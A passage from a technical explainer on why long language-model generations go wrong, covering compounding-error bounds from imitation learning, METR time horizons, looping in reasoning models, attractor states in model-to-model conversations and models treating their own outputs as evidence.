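Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100. On true prefixes the learner makes εT = 0.1 errors on average. Now suppose that the first error takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar and that it gets every later step wrong. An error at step 1 then costs 100 steps, an error at step 2 costs 99, and so on down to 1. Each has a probability of about ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is about

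ε × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050 ≈ 5

That is 50 times the number on true prefixes. Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, is 10 here because it counts every error as if it affected the full length of the sequence. Doubling T to 200 doubles the errors on true prefixes to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the unrepaired total, to about 19.

With a recovery rate of 0.2, an error lasts five steps on average. The expected total at 100 steps is about εT/r = 0.5, and it grows in proportion to length rather than length squared.

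According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell also used a decision process with three states to show that the bound can't be tightened in general. As in the A/B example, a low error rate on true prefixes doesn't limit what the learner does after leaving them. But actual errors can be far smaller than this worst-case bound, as they were for GPT-2 in Arora and colleagues' measurements.

In this literature, a task is recoverable if one wrong action does little harm, provided the expert takes over afterwards. Ordinary prose usually qualifies, since a competent writer who inherits a false sentence can correct it in the next one. But a learner that has seen only flawless behaviour may not know how to recover as the expert would. This is the reason for training it on the states its own actions lead to, a method covered later.

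### Why longer training texts can cancel the effect

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues analyze how small training makes ε. Their result removes the dependence on length, but it requires the set of models that training can choose from to include one that matches the source exactly.

Their result uses the Hellinger distance to compare two distributions over whole texts. To compute it, one takes the square root of each text's probability under each distribution, squares the difference between the two roots, and adds up these squares over all possible texts. The sum is the squared distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. For the A/B model with e = 0.01 and the source that writes only A, the squared distance is 0.79 for texts of 100 tokens and 1.99 for texts of 1,000.

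Suppose training picks the model with the lowest log loss from M candidates, using n texts from the source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the chosen model and the source is at most

2 × ln(M/δ) / n

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts. With a million candidates, 100,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.00037 and the distance at most 0.02. So if a grader gives each text a score from 0 to 1, the model's average can be at most 0.02 below the source's, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

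The share of generated texts that contain an error doesn't depend on length here, because longer training texts also provide more training. Suppose a candidate model has a flaw that appears once in every 1/e tokens. In n training texts of T tokens each, the flaw will appear about neT times. It can survive training only if it has hardly ever appeared, so e must be at most roughly 1/(nT). With 1,000 texts of 100 tokens, flaws rarer than about 1 in 100,000 tokens survive, so about one generated text in 1,000 contains an error. With 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, only flaws rarer than about 1 in a million survive, and again about one generated text in 1,000 contains an error.

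LeCun's formula still holds here, but e is no longer constant. It is inversely proportional to the length n of the training texts, so (1 − c/n)ⁿ is nearly the same for any large n. With c = 0.05, for example, it is about 95% at both 100 and 1,000 tokens.

This reasoning requires the model to use the same weights at every position, as language models do. If each position had its own predictor, longer texts would not give any of them more training data, and the dependence on length would return. The training texts must also be as long as the ones the model will generate. A model trained on 100-token texts has no such guarantee for a 10,000-token answer. The guarantee is only that the output will resemble the source, including its mistakes.

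When harm adds up token by token, rather than being scored once for the whole text, the worst case depends on the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the total grows at most in proportion to length. Human writers vary, and Foster and colleagues prove that for variable experts the total can grow quadratically. They can reduce this to linear growth if the task meets a condition similar to recoverability.

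Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, varying episode length. Relative to the expert, the robot did no worse in long episodes than in short ones, and the Atari player did slightly better. The performance of small language models also depended little on length, though those results were less clear.

### When no candidate matches the source

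No real network can exactly match the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, called misspecification, and find that next-token training can produce a much worse model than the best one available.

For example, suppose that one text in 1,000 in the training data is garbled, and that training must select one of two models. The specialist reproduces ordinary text perfectly but has an extra loss of 1 nat per token on garbled text. The generalist handles both kinds of text, but it has a 0.05% chance of an error on every token, which adds 0.0005 nats per token to its loss.

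For texts of 1,000 tokens, the specialist's extra loss is 1,000 nats on one text in 1,000, or 1 nat per text on average. The generalist's is 0.5 nats per text. Training therefore selects the generalist, and 39% of the texts it generates contain an error, although 99.9% of the specialist's would contain none. At 100 tokens training selects the same model, but only 5% of the generalist's texts contain an error, so selecting the wrong model does more harm as texts get longer.

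Rohatgi and colleagues compare the model that training chooses with the best available model by taking the ratio of their squared Hellinger distances from the data distribution. They prove that with ordinary next-token training, this ratio can grow in proportion to the length H, even when every candidate model assigns reasonable probabilities. If a candidate gives zero probability to something in the data, the ratio can be unbounded. They propose a modified loss that keeps it to roughly H. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do fundamentally better, including the per-step objectives used when a learner trains on its own states.

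The training data contains enough information to do better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate distributions over whole sequences, keeps the ratio below a constant at any length. But it requires solving a minimisation and a maximisation problem at once, which is impractical at any useful scale. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture from cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can reach a constant ratio even for a simple class of models that are linear in fixed features. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, extra computation allows a partial improvement, dividing the ratio by any chosen constant.

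Strictly, language models fall under this less favourable theorem. But the factor of H multiplies the error of the best available model, and that error shrinks as models grow. If the best model's squared distance is one in a billion, multiplying it by 10,000 gives only one in 100,000. The theorem also shows only that the worst case can happen for some sets of models and some sources, not that transformers trained on human text come anywhere near it.

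### Do only a few tokens carry the risk?

Another response to LeCun is that most tokens are safe. After "New York", the word "City" poses little danger, while a wrong name or a misplaced "not" can spoil everything after it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens and the rest, and give each group its own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

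They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and suggest that the error rate on other tokens approaches zero as the context grows. They also propose that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions.

The last proposal does almost all the work. Here is the probability of success if key tokens have an error rate of 1% and all others are always right:

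| How k grows | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | practically 0 |
| Square root of n | 73% | 4% |
| Natural logarithm of n | 93% | 89% |
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | 90% |

If key tokens are a constant 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential, only about 11 times slower. A constant share is the simplest reading of the measurements, and Arbuzov and colleagues describe the ratio of key tokens (k) to all tokens (n) as "small and stable", which conflicts with their proposal that k grows more slowly than n. Avoiding exponential decline also requires the error rate on ordinary tokens to fall fast enough as the text gets longer. If that rate stayed at 1 in 10,000, a text of 100,000 tokens would have almost no chance of being flawless, even with no key tokens at all.

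The measurements also don't fully support the claim, because the tokens that depend on distant context aren't necessarily the ones where a mistake would be fatal. In a long sum, a carried digit may depend only on the line above, but getting it wrong changes the answer.

Sampling several solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer can raise accuracy even when errors are uniform and independent. If each solution has a 37% chance of being right and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer will usually win the vote. In one well-known experiment, this kind of majority voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. That gain is compatible with uniform, independent errors, although Arbuzov and colleagues offer it as further evidence against them.

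They acknowledge that they are synthesizing other people's results, and that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same task. Risk is plausibly concentrated in a few places, which would explain why an average error rate per token is a poor guide. The claim that the number of such places stops growing is still a guess.

### A newer bound with the same premise

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, restates the pessimistic case more carefully. An output counts as acceptable if it is within some tolerance of a reference answer, and the measure of difference can ignore paraphrases, which answers the complaint that LeCun treats every slip as fatal. Suppose that whenever the output so far is acceptable, the next token has at least a probability ε of pushing it outside the tolerance. Majumdar proves that the probability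 of an acceptable output of length L is then at most

γ(L) × e^(−εL)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and γ(L) is a number no greater than 1 that accounts for the extra risk from small deviations already in the text.

Majumdar's argument doesn't require errors to be independent, so it is more general than LeCun's. But it assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference, which rules out recovery. That assumption suits exact copying but not a chain of thought in which the model writes a wrong answer and corrects it before the end. Foster and colleagues' result also calls the fixed minimum ε into question, since training on longer texts can lower it.

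Majumdar argues that errors spread less in code, where most dependencies are local, than in poetry, where an early word can affect everything that follows. As evidence, he estimates how strongly tokens depend on each other in 32-token outputs from five benchmarks, and finds mostly local patterns in code and mathematics and more diffuse ones in news summaries and stories. But his theorem doesn't establish this difference. It gives a lower limit on γ(L) for local dependencies and an upper limit for widespread ones, and both limits fall exponentially, so γ(L) could decline at the same rate in both cases.

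He also proves that a perfect checker, one that inspects the text during generation and replaces anything wrong, can only slow the decline or leave it unchanged. Such a checker is easier to build for code, where a compiler or a test can catch many mistakes soon after the model makes them.

### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

These arguments now have to account for models that complete very long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

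As a practical forecast, the claim that long outputs must fail is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time. By LeCun's formula, its rate of fatal errors would be about 1 in 144,000 tokens. Either fatal errors have become extremely rare, or models repair most of their mistakes, or both. The first explanation is compatible with his formula, but not with his conclusion that the problem needs a major redesign, unless reasoning before answering and running tests count as a major redesign.

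The result doesn't refute the algebra. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate has fallen to half, so models still fail more often on longer tasks. Compounding isn't the only reason, because a task that takes a person 27 hours usually requires more knowledge and better planning than one that takes 10 minutes.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If failures came from a constant risk per minute of human work, a model that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks. Human time is only a rough stand-in for the number of tokens, but this pattern is hard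 to explain with one fixed error rate.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's horizons allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The latest horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even the lower end would be far out of reach if models made a fatal error every few hundred tokens.

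The kind of task matters more. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons in other economically valuable work to differ by orders of magnitude. In software, an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so its recovery rate should be unusually high. The 27-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on equally long work where nothing alerts it to a mistake.

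## Why do some long generations end in repetition?

A model that can't finish a problem sometimes repeats the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. Repetition is mathematically guaranteed in the very long run, but the loops people see start far too early for that to explain them.

### What a finite context window guarantees

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Suppose the program drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one to a full window. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the number of possible prefixes is T + T² + … + Tᴷ, which is huge but finite. Under greedy decoding, each prefix leads to exactly one next prefix. A generation that never stops must therefore return to an earlier prefix, and from then on it repeats what followed the first time.

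With random sampling, generation is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that the probability of each full window eventually settles at a fixed value, whatever the prompt was. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a sampled text can always leave a loop, but how long that takes depends on temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, which allows 14 prefixes. The probabilities settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but at 0.2 they still hadn't settled after a million.

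None of this explains a loop that starts after a few hundred tokens. Until the window is full, each prefix is one token longer than the last, so no prefix can recur. GPT-3 (2020) has a window of 2,048 tokens, which allows about 10 to the power of 9,628 possible prefixes. The argument for greedy decoding guarantees only that a cycle will occur within that many steps.

Early in a loop, each new copy of a sentence changes the prefix. A model that wrote a fifth copy after seeing four writes a sixth after seeing five because the network responds to both prefixes in nearly the same way. That similarity depends on what the network learned in training.

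### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that beam search and low-temperature sampling can produce bland, repetitive text. They proposed nucleus sampling, the common truncation rule described earlier. Arora and colleagues' repetition figures for GPT-2 fit this pattern.

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times.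 A looser rule, with 10-grams and 10 appearances, mostly added false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

All nine models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. Distillation trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, usually a larger one. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest.

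Pipis and colleagues attribute the student model's extra looping to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. They also suspect the training data, because chains of thought contain so much rechecking and starting over. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, the reasoning models looped a lot, while ordinary instruction-following models looped very little.

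The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer, presented it, and then kept repeating phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Learning errors may also explain these loops, but the difficulty of the problems doesn't.

### When going back is easier than going forward

Pipis and colleagues propose that loops arise where the right step is hard to learn and a backward step is easy. Suppose that at one point in a solution, the teacher model takes the right step 70% of the time and otherwise restates something earlier. The student model learns the backward step easily but can't tell which of five possible steps is right.

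If the student put the whole 0.7 on one of the five forward steps, it would usually be wrong, and its training loss would be very high each time. It gets the lowest average loss by giving each of them 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14. The backward step keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most probable option, so greedy decoding goes back. The student restates the fact, arrives at the same point and goes back again. If there were only two forward steps it couldn't tell apart, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would go forward. With three, each would get about 0.23, which is less than 0.3, so greedy decoding would loop.

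Raising the temperature changes these probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the right step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

The student no longer goes back every time, but it still hasn't learned which step is right. Its chance of taking the right step could be at most one in six, even at infinite temperature, where all six options are equally likely. The teacher takes that step 70% of the time.

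To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to write routes through small maps. Each map had a start, a junction and five branches, one of which led to the goal. Choosing a branch is hard because the right choice depends on where each one ends, and Bachmann and Nagarajan had already shown that transformers fail to learn this choice from next-token training on such maps. Each move in the training routes went one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 or back to the start with probability 0.3.

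Under greedy decoding, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. On maps with shorter branches, where the choice was easier to learn, there was almost no looping.

In another version, the training routes sometimes included a wrong branch before the right one. At temperature 1, the model then reached the goal 72% of the time, but its routes averaged 67 steps. A perfect learner would have nearly always reached the goal, with an average of 25 steps.

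Something similar happened in a real model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, on one of the contest problems. The problem pairs twelve letters at random to make two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The model kept restating this alphabetical rule. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there with greedy decoding, five times each. The student looped every time, and the teacher never did.

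They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only 1 of the student's. Since both models had the same prefix, the text alone can't have caused the loop. However, this result comes from only one problem, and nobody could list the real model's options and their probabilities as one can for the maps.

### The same mistake at every return

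Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training routes so that each one followed a random branch of the five to its end and returned to the start if the branch was wrong. The ideal model gives each branch a probability of 20% at every visit to the start. The trained model's probabilities were only slightly off, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable branch, even if the difference is tiny.

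These small errors tended to repeat, and the model's top prediction at the junction stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time. If the errors had varied, the model would have tried different branches and soon found the goal. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of cases, and the most-visited branch in a route got about 12 visits on average. At every tested temperature above zero, the model succeeded about 99% of the time.

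At least part of a model's tendency to prefer the same branch again must come from its weights, because the second-ranked prediction also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never chose it. The model might also prefer a branch because it can read that it chose that branch before.

The model got stuck in a similar loop on a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It correctly calculated that the digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. It identified the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

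In this setting, raising the temperature is an adequate fix. At temperature 1, the map model's routes averaged 29.6 steps, almost the same as the 29.9-step average of its training routes. Changing the training routes also worked. When they were slightly less likely to re-enter a branch they had already visited, greedy decoding never repeated a branch and always reached the goal.

In the real reasoning models, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap that gets the model out of the loop without teaching it the missing step.

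### Why each copy makes the next more likely

At the start of a loop, a model's next-token probabilities look fairly normal. As copies of a sentence accumulate, the model assigns a higher and higher probability to another copy, so sampling at a moderate temperature might escape the loop after two copies but not after twenty.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this growth by making one training route in 1,000 go back and forth between the start and the junction forever. These routes were too rare to noticeably affect the model's early predictions. But once a generated route had gone back and forth several times, the probability of another return rose towards 1. In a model trained without the endless routes, that probability stayed roughly constant.

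A perfect predictor would do the same. An ordinary route goes from start to junction and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while an endless one always does. When a route reaches the junction after three such rounds, there is a 13% chance that it is endless and a 39% chance that it returns to the start again. After five rounds, these chances are 78% and 84%.

Continuing a loop need not be a learning error. Some pretraining documents repeat themselves many times, and one that has already repeated a line twenty times will probably repeat it again. Learning errors can start a loop, and accurate prediction can then keep it going. The same may be true of self-conditioning.

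### Repeated digits and repeated arguments

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require long exact arithmetic, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

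Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, including those not trained to reason. Long calculations can correctly produce repeating digits, and once these fill the recent text, the model may keep repeating them. Statement loops were mostly limited to reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had them in under 1% of its responses, while a reasoning model of the same size, distilled from R1, had them in 45%. Commercial models looped less, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still looped in about 5% of responses with thinking turned on.

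Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. But their figures for two families suggest that the answer depends on the kind of loop:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 19% | 10% |
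| Qwen3, 14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26% | 4% |

As models got larger, statement loops became rarer in both families, while numerical loops became more common in Qwen3. The AIME loops that Pipis and colleagues describe are mostly repeated statements, so the two studies may agree more than they seem to. The other study also finds no link between looping and distillation, but Pipis and colleagues made a different comparison, finding that students loop more than their own teachers on AIME.

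Duan and colleagues also examined the internals of two of the models. When a loop began, uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. They also compared the network's activations at the same word in successive copies of a sentence. In later copies, the cosine similarity came close to 1, its value for vectors that point in the same direction. The activations therefore hardly change even though the prefix keeps growing, so a loop can form long before any prefix recurs.

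Before a model began repeating itself word for word in a statement loop, it usually restated the same few ideas in different words and began many more sentences with "But" or "Wait". The researchers scored each sentence with a simple classifier based on the network's activations, and predicted a loop when the scores stayed high for long enough. Across eight models, this method caught 64 to 76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before the exact repetition began.

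It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal responses. About half of the test cases were loops, but if only 5% of responses looped, a detector that caught 75% of loops and flagged 28% of normal responses would raise about seven false alarms for each loop it caught.

The explanation for why loops persist is less certain. The models attend most to the very first tokens and the most recent ones, so once copies fill the recent text, they dominate the next prediction. This is plausible, but the researchers only observed this attention pattern and didn't alter it to see whether the loop would break.

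### Paraphrasing the same sentence again and again

A model can also settle into a pattern across separate calls. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The paraphrases usually settled into a cycle of two, in which each version closely resembled the one from two rounds before. Such a cycle is an attractor, a state or cycle that a process tends to move towards from many starting points. One sentence about the US Senate alternated between "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" and "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

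The finite-state argument is much more relevant here than it is to a single long text. Each round starts with only the latest version, so an earlier input can come back within a few rounds. This happened exactly in Geng and colleagues' example from the first section, where two sentences about a prologue alternated.

Repeated paraphrasing also encourages the model to alternate between two versions of a sentence. Each paraphrase must differ from its input, and the version before that input is a probable sentence that meets this requirement. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions and required something different from both, it cycled through three versions instead.

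The pattern persisted at higher temperatures, with different prompts, and when four models were switched from round to round. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to use more varied grammar, its versions two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase. Swapping words in 5% of the text weakened the cycle more than replacing them with synonyms did.

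### Conversations between copies of a model

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given no task. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. Over 30 turns, most conversations moved on to effusive thanks, cosmic unity, strings of emoji and near-empty messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not intentionally train for it.

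When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any of the spiritual material appeared. The extreme endings therefore depended partly on a setup that required more messages after the conversation would otherwise have ended. The Phi-4 models that repeated themselves after giving an answer were in a similar position. But having nothing left to do isn't the full explanation, because Claude also entered the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role.

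Some other models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from any particular model, but the model evidently matters as well, since three of the seven mostly stayed out of it under the same conditions.

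In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied more structured conversations. They had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each message into a vector representing its content and style. Different models' debates began in a common region, but each model ended in its own. This also happened when neither copy had a side to argue. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

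Ko and Geiping found that when copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions levelled off at a position typical of the model instead of growing more and more extreme. The blogger Scott Alexander's popular explanation of the bliss state is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn. Ko and Geiping's results don't support this as a general rule, but opinions on policy may behave differently from warmth or gratitude.

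The most common topics have also changed between versions of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, performativity for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. *Section 7*, from the same notes, lists uncertainty as the most common topic for Mythos Preview, and 55% of that model's conversations ended in coherent loops of commentary about the exchange instead of emoji or bliss. The notes don't identify which training changes were responsible.

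## Does a model treat its own words as evidence about the world?

A web page that says a museum closes at six is some evidence that it does, because whoever wrote the page probably knew. The same sentence is no evidence if a language model wrote it as a guess, but a model that learned from web pages may continue from its guess as if someone had checked it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a system treats its own action or statement as evidence about a fact it never observed. The term refers to an error in the probabilities the model assigns and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs in a human sense.

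### Two boxes and an expert

In each round of a game, one of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances either way. An expert learns which box has the prize and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many rounds. Each record includes which box the expert opened and what it contained, but not what the expert knew.

Half of the records read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize". The model learns to expect each box half the time, and to expect a prize after either one. Both are exactly right as predictions about the expert.

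Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, in line with the records, and the program adds the choice to the prefix. The model then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

The prefix is familiar, because half of the records begin with "box 1". The model has also learned its source perfectly, so if it wrote the outcome too, it would produce "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" equally often, as the records do. Its error is about a real box, whose contents don't depend on what the model writes.

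### Conditioning and intervening

Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box that someone opens. Bayes' rule gives the probability of θ after observing a:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) × P(θ′)

The sum covers both possible locations of the prize. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't. So when the expert opens box 1, the probability that it contains the prize is

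(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This is conditioning on the action, and it is correct because the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's choice did not. It opens box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so the same calculation gives

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Any other fixed probability would cancel in the same way, and therefore

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The do-operator, written do(a), denotes an intervention, in which something outside the usual process sets the action, so it no longer depends on its usual causes. The chance of finding the prize is then the average over its two possible locations, 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

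The location of the prize is a confounder, a factor that affects both the action and the outcome. In the records, the expert knows where the prize is and opens the winning box every time, so the model learns a link between opening a box and winning that doesn't hold for its own choices.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the right answer depends on what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, certainty would be justified. Fiction works this way. When a model writes that a character has red hair, the sentence makes it true in the story, and the model should rely on it afterward. Writing down a museum's closing time doesn't make it true, but the two kinds of sentence can look alike.

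### How failure can raise confidence

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer task with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best.

Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own choice, it multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6, as if the expert had picked it. The missing payout multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together they double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it pays nothing. Five failures in a row raise the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 89%. If the model treats its choices as interventions, it leaves out the factor of 6, and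 the same five failures lower the probability to about 0.1%.

In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show for conditioning, the model mostly kept choosing a wrong machine. In all three runs with interventions, it ended up choosing the best machine most of the time. The shopping agents mentioned earlier, which kept rewording a failed search, might be making a similar error, but no one has tested this.

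### When the delusion disappears

If a label on each box showed its contents, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The model's input would already include θ, so its choice could not change the probabilities. The delusion therefore requires a hidden factor that influenced the people in the training data. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to do little harm when the model's input contains enough information about the task. A question that comes with the relevant document is closer to that case than one the model must answer from memory.

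More records from the expert don't help, because each of them would also contain a prize. A larger model doesn't help either, because the small one already predicts the records perfectly. This problem differs from the drifting car in the first section, where a learner that could predict the expert exactly would need little extra training.

The records also can't show what should happen after the model makes a different choice. If the model picks box 2 where a record has box 1, that record can't continue from there. Switching to a record that begins with box 2 would be misleading, because in that record the prize was in box 2.

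### Training with an expert who can see the answer

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose uses two training signals. In one, which they call counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the model's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. The teaching is counterfactual because the expert's action didn't take place. Only the model's action enters the history, so the round continues from there.

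The model learns to predict observations through factual teaching, which is ordinary prediction of what actually happens. The model opens the box it chose, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the actual contents. Half the time it finds a frog, so it learns to predict a prize with probability ½. If the game continues after a frog, the expert points to the other box and the model learns to switch.

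This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training, including after the model makes mistakes. It also requires a real or simulated task that responds to the model's choices. The people who wrote a model's pretraining text can't serve as that expert. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from fixed records alone as an open problem.

Language adds a difficulty, because the same word can come from the user or the model. Ortega and colleagues say the model would have to learn each token in two forms, one for text it observes and one for text it generates. Three tokens from a vocabulary of two can form 8 histories, or 64 if each token also has two possible sources.

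A model that handled its own words correctly would still use them to interpret the user's. Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a text and the model writes the second. The second word should not change the model's estimate of what the user knows, but the model needs it to interpret the third, just as a listener needs to know the question to understand an answer.

A different remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results, which a later section covers.

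### A guess about an author

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, apply the idea to a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper. The model guesses "Maxwell", the guess becomes part of the prefix, and the model then writes more about Maxwell's authorship. The hidden factor is what human writers knew when they named an author, for example from the title page.

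Real text contains some errors, so the effect should be weaker than with the boxes. Suppose the model gives Maxwell a probability of 20%, and people who name an author in such texts are right 95% of the time. If the model reads a person's statement that Maxwell wrote the paper, it should raise the probability to about 95%, but if it sampled the name itself, it should keep the probability at 20%. A model that can't distinguish the two cases will use 95% in both.

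### Hallucinations that snowball

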